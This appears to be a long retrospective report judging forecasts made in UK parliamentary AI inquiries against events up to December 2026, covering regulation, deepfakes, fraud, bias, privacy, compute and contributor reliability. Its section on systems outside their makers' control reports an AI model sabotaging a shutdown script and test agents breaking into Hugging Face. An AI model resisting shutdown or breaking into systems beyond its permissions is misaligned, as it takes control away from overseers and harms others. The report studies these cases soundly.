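The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) challenges the policy most directly. The committee found in November that Britain had no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced models, and that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee that the government would see a model before release, hear about accidents, or get a company to act when the two disagreed about safety. It listed ten gaps, including the lack of any power to stop a release.

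Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that ministers preferred to seek an international agreement first, through Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a British law on the most advanced models because the country might then lose access to them. He also opposed a legal duty to let independent experts test models before release (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, 2026).

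In 2016 people feared that regulation would hold back British inventors, but ten years later the fear was that foreign companies would leave Britain out. ORBIT anticipated part of this when it told the Lords that leading technology companies could easily change jurisdiction and that Britain would need to work with other countries. Experience in the European Union partly supports Reynolds. American companies have delayed several AI products there, often citing its data and competition rules, but have usually released them in the end.

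### Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It covers all sectors, but its duties depend on what a system is for:

- It bans a few uses outright, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour.
- "High-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, must meet standards for data, record-keeping and human oversight.
- A chatbot must make clear that it is a machine.
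- Most other software, such as a spam filter, has no new duties.

The Act therefore borrows the Royal Society's idea that risk depends on the application. Since August 2025, it has also imposed separate duties on companies that develop general-purpose models. The European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, contained almost nothing about such models. Lawmakers added most of these rules during negotiations, after ChatGPT appeared.

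The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as machinery (The National Law Review, July 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The Act's central rules will therefore begin to apply more than six and a half years after the first draft.

The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to make fake naked pictures of real people. The ban began to apply in December 2026 (European Commission, December 2026, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*). Lawmakers could therefore tighten one part of the Act while loosening another, but they acted only after people had begun using these apps to hurt others.

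The United States has no equivalent federal law. President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government in 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That April Congress passed a narrow law requiring websites to remove intimate images, including AI fakes, posted without the consent of the person shown. On 2 June 2026 Trump ordered a federal review of powerful new models before release. Two days later, one peer in the Lords debate called the review compulsory and another called it voluntary.

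States have done more. California now requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, but postponed it. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026), strong federal legislation looked much more likely after that month's elections, though it would still need Trump's signature.

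### What governments did and what would have worked

Some of these forecasts are about what governments and companies would do, and can be checked against later events. Where a forecast is only implied, the verdict applies to the assumption behind the advice.

| Forecast | Stated or implied | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kemp Little: detailed law would struggle to keep up with the technology | Stated | Borne out |
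| Ruiz Diaz: existing regulators could learn to handle AI | Implied | Partly borne out |
| Law Society: Parliament would fill gaps once they became clear | Implied | Partly borne out |
| Lynch: voluntary measures can't work | Stated | Partly borne out |
| Burbidge: customers would favour companies with ethics boards | Stated | Too vague to score |
| British government: the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation would get a basis in law (an aim) | Stated | Not borne out |

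Kemp Little's warning was the best of these, since the EU had to rewrite its AI Act to cover chatbots before passing it, and then amend it two years later. The Law Society's assumption held for driverless cars, which got their own Act in 2024, but not for the most advanced models. Reger's hope that Britain would be an exception also came true, although he stated it too vaguely to score.

techUK thought early regulation might stifle innovation, Bristows thought it would build trust, and Ruiz Diaz thought a new regulator might duplicate the work of others. Britain did not pass an AI law or create an AI regulator, so these predictions were never tested and it would be unfair to score them.

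Comparison with other countries is of limited help in judging how an AI law affects investment, because what a country would have attracted without the law has to be guessed. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that investment in AI rises from 100 to 300 in Britain and from 100 to 220 in a country with an AI law. The law cost that country 80 if its investment would otherwise have matched Britain's, but only 10 if it has fewer investors and would have reached 230 without the law.

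Europe was already behind the United States in AI investment before it had an AI Act, so its position today doesn't show that the Act caused the gap. Britain's lack of a law doesn't show that waiting to legislate worked, either. The best evidence will come from what companies do under the EU's high-risk rules, which start about three months after the Lords' ten-year horizon ends.

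## Warnings of harm, and what the evidence missed

Contributors to the inquiries warned of quite a few harms, and most of these have since happened in some form. People have used AI to fake politicians' voices, defraud companies and pick faces out of crowds. But the evidence contains very little about copyright, companion chatbots or electricity, which were among the main subjects of debate about AI in 2026.

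### Faked video and personalised fraud

The report of the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence opens with an imaginary day in which an MP is in trouble over a video that seems to show her attacking her party leader in private. She claims somebody copied her face into it, and the experts can't agree. Something similar happened in October 2025, when the Conservative MP George Freeman had to say that a video in which he appeared to defect to Reform UK was fake. Two years earlier, a fake recording of Keir Starmer swearing at his staff had spread during Labour's conference.

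By the time the committee wrote its report, a company called Lyrebird had copied the voices of Barack Obama and Donald Trump, and the peers had visited the BBC and seen a program that could copy anyone's voice. Accenture, Future Intelligence and Konstantinos Karachalios of the engineering body IEEE warned that people would use AI to make fake news.

The committee's fear of a world in which "nothing we see or hear can be taken on trust" has so far proved too gloomy, at least for Britain. The Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral cases of AI-made fakes or disinformation during the 2024 general election and found no evidence that they changed the result. American campaigns have gone further. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (Fortune, October 2026) described a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate and reported that more than 70 per cent of 220 campaign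 videos made at least partly with AI did not disclose it, though some only used AI in place of stock footage.

The Lords' scene leaves open whether the MP is telling the truth. This may be its cleverest feature, because once convincing fakes exist, a politician can also dismiss real footage as fake. In August 2024, Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd waiting for Kamala Harris was made with AI.

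The Future of Humanity Institute told the Lords committee that AI could automate "spear phishing", in which a fraudster tailors an email to one victim. Such an email might imitate the writing style of the victim's partner and ask for a bank login. The committee also cited a 100-page report on the malicious use of AI. Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, explains that the report had 26 authors from 14 institutions and grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford. The Future of Humanity Institute was one of those institutions, so the committee's two sources overlapped.

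NCC Group, a cybersecurity company, gave the Lords the best account of why this would happen. It called criminal use of AI "inevitable" once criminals decided that it was "economically rational". An email is worth sending if

*pV* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that it works, *V* is what it brings in and *c* is what it costs to write. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one personalised email in 1,000 succeeds and brings in £2,000, so each is worth £2 on average. A fraudster who pays someone £5 to research and write each email loses £3 every time. If a language model does it for a penny, the fraudster gains £1.99 every time and may as well write to a million people.

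Costs do seem to have fallen this far. In 2023 the researcher Julian Hazell used OpenAI's models to write personalised phishing emails to more than 600 British MPs, at a fraction of a cent each. Heiding and colleagues (2024) tested phishing emails on 101 people. Of those sent emails that AI had researched and written, 54 per cent clicked the link, the same share as for emails by human experts. For ordinary spam, the share was 12 per cent. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute warned that AI agents might also gain a victim's trust in conversation before attacking.

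Criminals have used AI to fake video calls as well as emails. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which all the colleagues on screen were fakes. Nobody knows what share of fraud now involves AI, because victims usually can't tell whether it was used.

### Biased decisions

Ansgar Koene (2017), who studied bias in algorithms at the University of Nottingham, told the Lords in *Written evidence (AIC0208)* that using AI to support decisions carried "a great deal of risk" of unfair or discriminatory results. He included cases where a person makes the final decision but a program shapes it. He thought the risk would grow as systems became more complicated, because each added stage can introduce errors. For example, if each stage independently has a 5 per cent chance of introducing a bias, a ten-stage process has about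 a 40 per cent chance of containing at least one.

He also thought that developers naturally build systems that work best for people like themselves. His example was Joy Buolamwini, a Black researcher at MIT who had to put on a white mask for some face-detection software to work on her. Within six months Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) published *Gender Shades*, which tested three companies' programs for telling men from women. The error rate reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men.

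Such problems have continued. In December 2025 the Home Office published tests of software that British police use to search for suspects' faces. At one setting, the software produced false matches for 0.04 per cent of white people, 4.0 per cent of Asian people and 5.5 per cent of Black people. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud in a campaign that used a risk-scoring system which took nationality into account. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

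Koene was right, but his prediction was a safe one because there was already evidence for it. He, Privacy International and the entrepreneur Will Crosthwait all cited the same 2016 investigation of an American program that scores defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. The investigation had found that the program was more likely to overestimate the risk for Black defendants.

His more original point was that a completely unbiased algorithm is sometimes impossible to build. The committee put more faith in representative data and diverse teams of developers. The program for scoring defendants shows why those may not be enough. Suppose a similar program assesses two groups of 100 people each, and 50 people in group A and 20 in group B will reoffend. In both groups, it labels 80 per cent of those who will reoffend as high risk, and 80 per cent of the people it labels high risk do reoffend.

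| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high risk correctly | 40 | 16 |
| Labelled high risk wrongly | 10 | 4 |
| Will not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Share of these labelled wrongly | 20% | 5% |

The label is equally reliable in both groups, but a person in group A who would not reoffend is four times as likely to get it as one in group B. Chouldechova (2017) showed that a gap of this kind is unavoidable when the groups reoffend at different rates and the predictions are imperfect. People have to choose which kind of fairness matters more, and they can't settle that by collecting more data.

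Koene was already chairing a group writing a technical standard on algorithmic bias. The IEEE published the standard in early 2025, more than seven years after he told the Lords about it.

### Profiling and privacy

Kaltheuner and Polatin-Reuben (2017) wrote *Submission of evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee* for the campaign group Privacy International. Their main warning was that programs could infer "highly sensitive information" from data that looked harmless. They cited a study of 58,000 Americans in which a model used Facebook Likes to tell gay men from straight men in 88 per cent of cases. That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the model only had to pick out the gay man from a pair containing one man from each group, which is much easier than finding the gay men in a whole town.

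Language models made this kind of inference easy. Staab and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 Reddit users' posts and asked it to guess facts such as their location, income and sex. A person who complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", for instance, probably drives in Melbourne. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time.

Kaltheuner and Polatin-Reuben also warned that AI could re-identify people in anonymised data, and Olivier Thereaux of the Open Data Institute agreed. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, found this view frustrating and said that some anonymisation was "sufficient". The committee sided with her for most purposes. Later research gives more support to the warning. Rocher and colleagues (2019) estimated that 15 ordinary facts, such as age and marital status, would correctly identify 99.98 per cent of Americans in any data set. Denham could still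 reply that a determined researcher is a different threat from an ordinary company that has to obey the law.

The submission's examples of face recognition also remain relevant. It described FindFace, a Russian app that matched photographs of strangers to their social media profiles with 70 per cent reliability. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police's live cameras scanned about 3.1 million faces in London and raised ten false alarms, eight of them about Black people. The technology had become far more accurate, which makes wrongful accusations less likely but also makes it much more effective for tracking a particular person.

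Some of the predictions were too vague to test. Kaltheuner and Polatin-Reuben wrote that cameras and drones might "tomorrow" transcribe conversations by lip-reading, and that marketers could judge people's creditworthiness from their photographs. They also assumed that companies would have to infer people's secrets, and didn't expect hundreds of millions of people to type them into a chatbot.

### Was data the scarce resource?

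Many contributors thought that data would determine who gained from AI. Nick Jennings, who sat on the Royal Society's machine learning group, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that data was "the fuel" for algorithms. Mike Lynch wrote to the Lords that "data is everything in machine learning". He described a loop in which having more data strengthens a company's market position, which brings it still more data. Richard Susskind saw an "unprecedented concentration of wealth and power" in a few companies, including Alphabet, Amazon and Tencent. In Washington, Chris Nicholson expected power to shift to whoever could best collect and act on huge amounts of data.

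This view was reasonable when programs learned from labelled examples. Mercedes Bunz told the Lords that the ImageNet project, which built a collection of labelled pictures, had employed 48,940 people in 167 countries at its peak to sort about 14 million images.

Language models weakened the argument, because they need no labelled data. OpenAI, which had no search engine or social network, trained GPT-3 mostly on text from the open web. The Center for Data Innovation had told the Lords why this could happen. It wrote that data is "non-rivalrous", meaning that one company can use it without stopping another from doing so.

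Computer chips are different, since a chip that is busy training one company's model can't train another's. The number of calculations needed to train a language model is roughly

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of adjustable numbers in the network and *D* is the number of tokens it reads. For GPT-3, with 175 billion adjustable numbers and about 300 billion tokens, this comes to about 3 × 10²³ calculations. Hoffmann and colleagues found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that *N* and *D* should grow together. Ten times as much text therefore calls for a network ten times as large and 100 times as much calculation. The text may be free, but the calculation isn't.

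The Lords committee's list of dominant technology companies doesn't include Nvidia, whose sales to data centres rose from about $1.9 billion in its 2018 financial year to $115 billion in its 2025 financial year. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, November 2026).

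American policy towards China also suggests that chips matter more than data. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia's chips in overseas data centres.

In 2017 Ordnance Survey, Britain's mapping agency, told the Lords that it had an "abundance of labelled data" but that a lack of processing power was one of its major difficulties. Brockman made the general case for computing power to Congress the following year.

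Koene expected AI markets to keep growing for five years, driven by data and processing power. After that, he expected progress to "probably depend less" on either and more on scientific breakthroughs, perhaps even in research on consciousness. The five years ended in September 2022, just before companies began spending far more on computing power than ever before. New training methods also mattered after that, but companies used them in addition to the extra computing power.

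Lynch's loop still works in some markets. In September 2025 an American judge ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors, partly to undo the advantage it had gained from having the most users. Hospital records and recordings of rare road accidents are also hard for a newcomer to get. Contributors who feared concentration were right that a few giants would become more powerful, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon did well out of AI largely because they could afford the data centres.

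### Autonomous weapons

Article 36 is a British campaign group named after a treaty provision that requires states to review new weapons. In *Ensuring meaningful human control* (2016), a summary of its submission to the Commons, the group complained that British policy on autonomous weapons was not based on any vision of AI's role in society. It wanted governments to agree how much control people must keep over the use of force. In *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2016), it urged Britain to support talks on a ban that December.

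Britain opposed a ban on fully autonomous weapons. In September 2017 the Ministry of Defence stated that such weapons did not exist and were unlikely to "for many years, if at all". That claim depended heavily on the ministry's definition, which required a machine to understand "higher-level intent and direction". Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at Sheffield, told the Lords that this set the bar so high that the definition was meaningless. The American definition required only that a weapon could select and attack targets by itself once someone had switched it on.

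Witnesses also disagreed about whether existing weapons were autonomous. Alvin Wilby of the arms company Thales thought that Israel's Harpy drone, which circles an area and decides which target to attack, was autonomous. Sharkey thought it was too simple to count. The committee gave the government eight months to adopt a definition closer to other countries'. In December 2023 another Lords committee was still asking for a usable definition.

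The question now matters in practice because both sides in the war in Ukraine use drones that can lock on to a target and finish the attack alone if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. A person has usually chosen the target, so these drones fall well short of the ministry's definition but come fairly close to the American one.

Article 36 was right that the problem would become pressing, but it had little success in getting the law it wanted. Its May 2024 submission to the UN still described an international legal instrument as "urgently needed" (Article 36, 2024). After the American and Chinese presidents met in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026) noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* that no written statement from the talks contained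 the agreement.

### Systems outside their makers' control

At the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's hearing in May 2016, the MP Jim Dowd asked whether people feared that autonomous systems might become impossible to control. Philip Nelson of Research Councils UK called the fears understandable, but thought people could put them aside if engineers tested the systems properly. Dowd then asked how anyone could be sure that a learning system was learning what its makers intended. Jennings admitted that checking such systems was something "we do not really know how to do in its general form".

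Jennings's answer has held up better than Nelson's. Nelson was thinking of driverless cars, which engineers can test against a clear standard, but nobody has a complete list of what a general-purpose model should not do.

The bluntest warning came from Christopher Brouns, who signed his response to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as "Citizen". He asked officials to imagine a machine that understood people could turn it off and did not want them to. "Our goose will be cooked," he wrote. At least some of this came from the film *Terminator*, but MIRI worried about the same behaviour for more technical reasons.

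In 2025 Palisade Research, a safety organisation, gave OpenAI's o3 model some mathematics problems and warned it that a script would soon shut the computer down. The model sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. o3 may have learned in training to finish its tasks, so the result doesn't show that it wanted to survive, but the practical problem is much the same either way. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the independent evaluator METR (August 2026) described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*.

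British officials had changed their tone by then. A briefing by the House of Lords Library quotes the head of MI5, the domestic security service, on possible future risks from AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". In December 2025 the minister Baroness Lloyd wrote that the possibility of general AI and superintelligence "must be taken seriously".

### The fear of a backlash

Some contributors were more worried about how the public would react to AI. Baroness Harding, University College London and the Royal Academy of Engineering feared that people would turn against it as they had turned against genetically modified (GM) crops in the 1990s. Jennings told MPs that the people in charge of GM crops hadn't engaged the public early enough. Involve, a charity that promotes public participation, wrote that the government's success with AI would depend largely on whether its policies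 took account of people's concerns.

The Lords committee thought the cause was that the companies behind GM crops had struggled to explain what shoppers would gain, so people concluded that the benefits would go to big corporations. It expected much of AI's benefit to come behind the scenes too, so it wanted businesses to offer the public useful products that clearly relied on AI.

OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, and Google's Gemini app has more than a billion monthly users, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (October 2026). Yet many people dislike AI. In a poll for AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent said too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data,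 November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them.

A person can use a chatbot at work and still fear for their job, so these figures are consistent. AI products have not met the kind of rejection that GM food met in Europe. Customers there rejected it, British supermarkets were removing it from their own-brand products by 1999, and the European Union approved no new GM crops for about six years.

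Opposition has instead appeared in election campaigns and local resistance to data centres. The research group Data Center Watch estimated that local opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion of American data centre projects between May 2024 and March 2025. In the 2026 midterm elections, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* by the law firm WilmerHale (November 2026). Contributors were therefore partly right about the hostility, although they were thinking of Britain and most of this evidence is American. They were wrong to expect useful products to prevent it.

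### Verdicts on the warnings

| Claim | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Accenture, Future Intelligence and Karachalios: people could use AI to create fake news | Borne out |
| Future of Humanity Institute: AI could automate personalised fraud | Borne out |
| NCC Group: attackers will inevitably use AI | Borne out |
| Koene: AI decisions risk being unfair or discriminatory | Borne out |
| Koene: progress after five years will depend less on data and processing power | Not borne out |
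| Kaltheuner and Polatin-Reuben: AI can infer sensitive facts from ordinary data | Borne out |
| Kaltheuner and Polatin-Reuben: cameras may transcribe speech by lip-reading | Too vague to score |
| Lynch: data gives companies an advantage that keeps growing | Partly borne out |
| Article 36: human control over weapons will become a pressing problem (implied) | Borne out |
| Brouns: machines will resist being turned off | Partly borne out |
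| Harding and others: the public may turn on AI as it did on GM crops | Partly borne out |

Several of these contributors said only that harm "could" occur or was a "risk". Their claims count as borne out because the harm did occur, but they deserve less credit than NCC Group, which made a firm prediction.

### What the evidence missed

The eight developments listed below, used to measure coverage, come from the news of 2026, not from the submissions. The search covered only the submissions and hearings quoted in these sections and the Lords committee's account of what others told it, which are a small part of all the evidence given. The Lords' contributors also included the governments of Canada and Japan, according to UK Parliament's *Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee publishes written evidence*. Any of several hundred contributors may have raised an item marked "not found".

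| Development | Who raised it |
|---|---|
| Copyright suits over training data | Not found in the evidence searched |
| Companion chatbots and their effect on minors | Not found in the evidence searched |
| Data centres' demand for electricity | Not found in the evidence searched |
| Export controls on chips | Not found in the evidence searched |
| AI-written code | Not found in the evidence searched |
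| AI-made sexual images of real people | Not found in the evidence searched |
| AI-made political advertising | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in part |
| AI-made scientific discoveries | Stephen Muggleton, in part (oral evidence) |

The evidence covered two of the eight harms on the list, or a quarter. Adding the seven harms discussed above, from faked video to loss of control, would raise this to nine of 15, or 60 per cent. But that would overstate how much the evidence anticipated, since those seven would be included only because contributors raised them.

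The evidence came close to anticipating the copyright disputes over AI training. Kaltheuner and Polatin-Reuben wrote that people often didn't know companies were using their data to train AI, but they treated this as a privacy problem. Koene mentioned copyright only as a reason companies might keep their own code secret. Authors and artists later objected that companies had copied their work. The Rio Times reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026) that Anthropic settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, with final approval in July 2026.

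The nearest thing to a warning about AI companions was a speech by Rees in the Lords debate of November 2018, which was not evidence to the inquiry. Rees hoped that people would never accept machines as substitutes for the teaching assistants who read stories to children. By 2025, 72 per cent of American teenagers had tried an AI companion, according to a Common Sense Media survey. Character.AI, which had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 (*Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, Futurism, October 2026). Forty-two attorneys general then objected to a sale of its users' chats (*42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, TechSpot, November 2026).

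Anyone who accepted Brockman's forecast could have worked out that AI would need much more electricity. He expected the computing power behind the largest training runs to grow about 145,000-fold in five years. If chips became more efficient at the pace of Moore's law, they would do about ten times as much work per unit of electricity, so the electricity for one such run would still grow about 14,500-fold. Even at the slower growth in computing power that Epoch AI later measured, it would grow 100- to 300-fold. American data centres' share of the country's electricity use rose from about 1.9 per cent in 2018 to 4.4 per cent in 2023.

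Bunz came closest to anticipating export controls when she said she wanted Britain to reduce its "algorithmic dependence on U.S. products", but she was thinking of software and data. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Since November 2026 it has also required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026) explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*. Copyright, electricity and export controls all became issues because of very large models trained on huge amounts of people's writing, so contributors who didn't expect such models had little chance of foreseeing any of the three.

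Witnesses could have warned about fake sexual images, because face-swapping software already existed and the committee mentioned it. Kaltheuner and Polatin-Reuben reported that people had used FindFace to find the real names of performers in adult films. Later apps could add a person's face to an adult film even if that person had never made one.

The Leverhulme Centre partly anticipated what would happen to political advertising. It told the Lords that algorithms could tailor messages to huge numbers of individuals and blur the line between persuasion and manipulation. In the 2026 midterms, campaigns and their supporters spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to a count cited by Nieman Lab (November 2026) in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...*. But tailoring may matter less than the centre thought.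 Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had chatbots discuss politics with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, and found that personalising the arguments made little difference to how persuasive they were, while filling them with factual claims, some of them false, had a larger effect.

John McNamara of IBM came closer to anticipating how voters would use AI. He described to the Lords a personal AI that would recommend "who to vote for and why". In AP-NORC's October 2026 poll, 21 per cent of American adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue.

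Muggleton, a computer scientist, told MPs in 2016 that machines could sort through millions of hypotheses and present the best ones to scientists, much as a telescope extends what an astronomer can see. He expected people to stay in charge of the research. But when OpenAI tested its model on research problems in mathematics in 2026, it mostly gave the model one prompt per problem and let it work without further guidance.

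## Which contributors were most reliable

No type of contributor was reliable on every subject. Campaign groups predicted harms well, OpenAI best predicted what AI would learn to do, and lawyers foresaw how quickly a detailed law would become outdated. Academics who worked on AI made more clearly wrong predictions than any other group, though they also addressed harder questions.

The evidence for this is limited because only 50 claims have a verdict so far, counting those in the tables and Joanna Bryson's forecast about human knowledge. Of these, 14 were borne out, 14 were partly borne out, 10 were not borne out, 10 were too vague to score and two are not yet due. The nine groups below made 34 of the 50 claims, and the rest came from officials, charities, investors, a doctor and smaller companies. Two claims appear in two rows because people from both groups made them.

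| Group | Claims | Verdicts | Foresaw | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic AI researchers | 9 | 1 borne out, 3 partly, 3 not, 1 not yet due, 1 too vague | Biased decisions; AI that could express much of human knowledge | How far larger networks would get |
| AI laboratories (OpenAI only) | 3 | 1 borne out, 1 partly, 1 too vague | Larger networks gaining abilities | The exact growth in computing power |
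| Large technology companies | 1 | 1 borne out | Little net loss of jobs | No scored claim on capability or harms |
| Consultancies | 3 | 1 borne out, 1 not, 1 not yet due | AI-made fake news | Whose work would change first |
| Lawyers | 3 | 1 borne out, 2 partly | Detailed laws dating quickly | One model serving every sector |
| Learned societies and professional bodies | 8 | 3 borne out, 3 partly, 2 too vague | Uneven progress; pressure on routine office work | Software that writes and draws |
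| Campaign groups | 5 | 2 borne out, 2 partly, 1 too vague | Profiling; autonomous weapons | People telling chatbots their secrets |
| Institutes studying catastrophic risk | 3 | 1 borne out, 2 too vague | Personalised fraud | How much AI would learn from ordinary writing |
| Members of the public | 1 | 1 partly | AI that resists being turned off | Lorry drivers keeping their jobs |

Some contributors could be listed in a different row. Fei-Fei Li was a Stanford professor who also worked for Google, and Richard Susskind, listed here as a lawyer, could be listed as an academic.

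Events have settled too few of the claims to rank the contributors by percentage score. If a partly correct claim earns half a point, the academics score 2.5 out of seven, or 36 per cent, and campaign groups score three out of four, or 75 per cent. OpenAI also scores 75 per cent, but from only two claims, and a third claim that proved wrong would cut its score to 50 per cent.

### The subject mattered more than the group

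Harms were much easier to predict than progress. Six of the 11 claims in the table on harms proved fully correct, compared with one of the 10 about how far away general AI was. A warning in 2017 that people would use AI for fraud would come true as long as some fraudsters tried it, whereas predicting where AI research was going required being right about the whole field.

The subjects of their claims explain much of the gap in reliability between academics and campaigners. Six of the academics' nine claims were about the progress of AI, while three of the campaign groups' five were about harms. Ansgar Koene, who made claims of both kinds, was right that automated decisions would be biased but wrong about what would drive progress after 2022. Privacy International was right about profiling, but its submission gave no indication that a program would soon be able to write an essay.

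Michael Wooldridge was right that cars would be able to drive themselves, but he expected them on British motorways too soon. He told the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in October 2017 that the technology for driverless cars was "solved". He thought it "entirely plausible" that they would be on British motorways within five years and the norm within 20. Cars can now drive themselves in several cities, but in October 2022 none was carrying passengers on British motorways without a driver. At the same hearing, Wooldridge was sceptical about general AI, and there he expected too little progress.

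### Whether knowledge of research helped

The academics' record doesn't support the reasonable guess that AI researchers would be best at forecasting progress in their field. All three of their outright misses were about what would make AI better. Wooldridge expected progress to stay with narrow tasks that had plenty of examples, he and Li looked to brain science, and Koene expected scientific breakthroughs to matter more than data and processing power. Researchers spend their careers looking for new ideas, which may have led them to underrate what existing ideas could achieve with more computing power.

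Michael Osborne, an Oxford machine-learning researcher, correctly told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in June 2016 that recent progress owed less to fundamental advances in algorithms than to applying existing technology to narrow problems. He inferred from this that general AI was "a very distant prospect". Greg Brockman of OpenAI also thought the basic method was old, but concluded that it would go further with more computing power. Osborne called himself a "personal critic of deep learning" because he thought its results were harder to verify than those of some other methods. That was a sound objection to using deep learning in a hospital, but it had little bearing on how capable the technology would become.

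Brockman's advantage was probably inside knowledge rather than general expertise. OpenAI had measured the growth in computing power and was training the networks in question, so he knew things that a professor elsewhere might not. Bryson had no such advantage and still made the best forecast about language, which is one reason not to overrate inside knowledge.

Practical experience helped in cybersecurity. Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute, who had worked on security in industry, told the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in November 2017 that he had seen no AI malware on company networks. He expected attackers' tools to become more intelligent over the next five to ten years, first those used by states and then those used by others. This forecast is not among the 50, but its timing was good. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a criminal had used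 its model to help extort money from at least 17 organisations, and that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used it to attack about 30 targets. It is less clear whether states came first.

### The effect of interests

A contributor's interests were a fair guide to the direction of its forecasts but a poor guide to their accuracy. Microsoft and ABB, which sold the technology, told MPs that it would help workers more than it replaced them. So far they have been right about the total number of jobs. OpenAI, whose work seemed more urgent if general AI was close, was right that larger networks would keep gaining abilities. Both forecasts were among the better ones in the evidence.

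Technology companies were less convincing about control. In February 2023 the MP Katherine Fletcher asked witnesses at the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee about AI that plans far ahead, such as a system that is told to cure climate change and decides to get rid of all the cows. Hugh Milward of Microsoft, which had recently invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, replied that he did not know what a long-term planning algorithm was and that his company was not developing one. Jen Gennai of Google was less worried about AI getting out of control because, she said, people design it and set its objectives. Three years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which shows that people can set a system's objective without determining how it will pursue it.

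Both companies also wanted the government to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. This would clearly serve their interests by putting more of the burden on their customers. But the Royal Society and Wooldridge, who had no model to sell, had given similar advice, so the companies' interest is not enough reason to dismiss it.

Forecasts that went against a contributor's interests deserve some extra weight. The Royal College of Radiologists represents the people who read scans, yet it told the Lords that AI could replace one of the two readers in breast screening, and a large trial has since supported this. The example is imperfect because the profession was short of staff and had less to fear from automation than most.

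Interests may do more damage by influencing whom a government hears. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee in April 2026 that people with "supply-side interests" dominated the advice going to the science department. He meant companies that provide infrastructure and want the government to buy or support it. Lawrence had interests too, as he was chief scientist of an AI company and wanted more attention for universities and small businesses. If he was right, accurate forecasts from people with nothing to sell may have reached fewer officials.

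### Willingness to be definite

Contributors were wrong far more often when they gave dates. Five of the eight decided claims that named a date or period failed, compared with five of the 30 that named neither.

| | Borne out | Partly borne out | Not borne out |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a date or period | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Without one | 13 | 12 | 5 |

The people who gave dates did not necessarily know less, because a dated claim can also fail by coming true late. The first forecast in Contact Centre Systems had to come true by 2020, whereas a claim that AI "could" cause some harm had until the day of scoring.

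Four of the eight dated claims came from outside the nine groups, and all four failed. Dates therefore explain more about individual contributors than about differences between groups such as academics and campaigners. The institutes that study catastrophic risk do stand out for vagueness, since two of their three claims were too vague to score, compared with one of the academics' nine.

### Reasons to discount some of the records

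OpenAI deserves less credit for its forecast because it helped to bring about what it predicted. Brockman told Congress that computing power would keep growing, and his company then used a great deal of it. Without OpenAI's spending, larger language models might have taken several more years to appear, and Wooldridge would have seemed right for longer.

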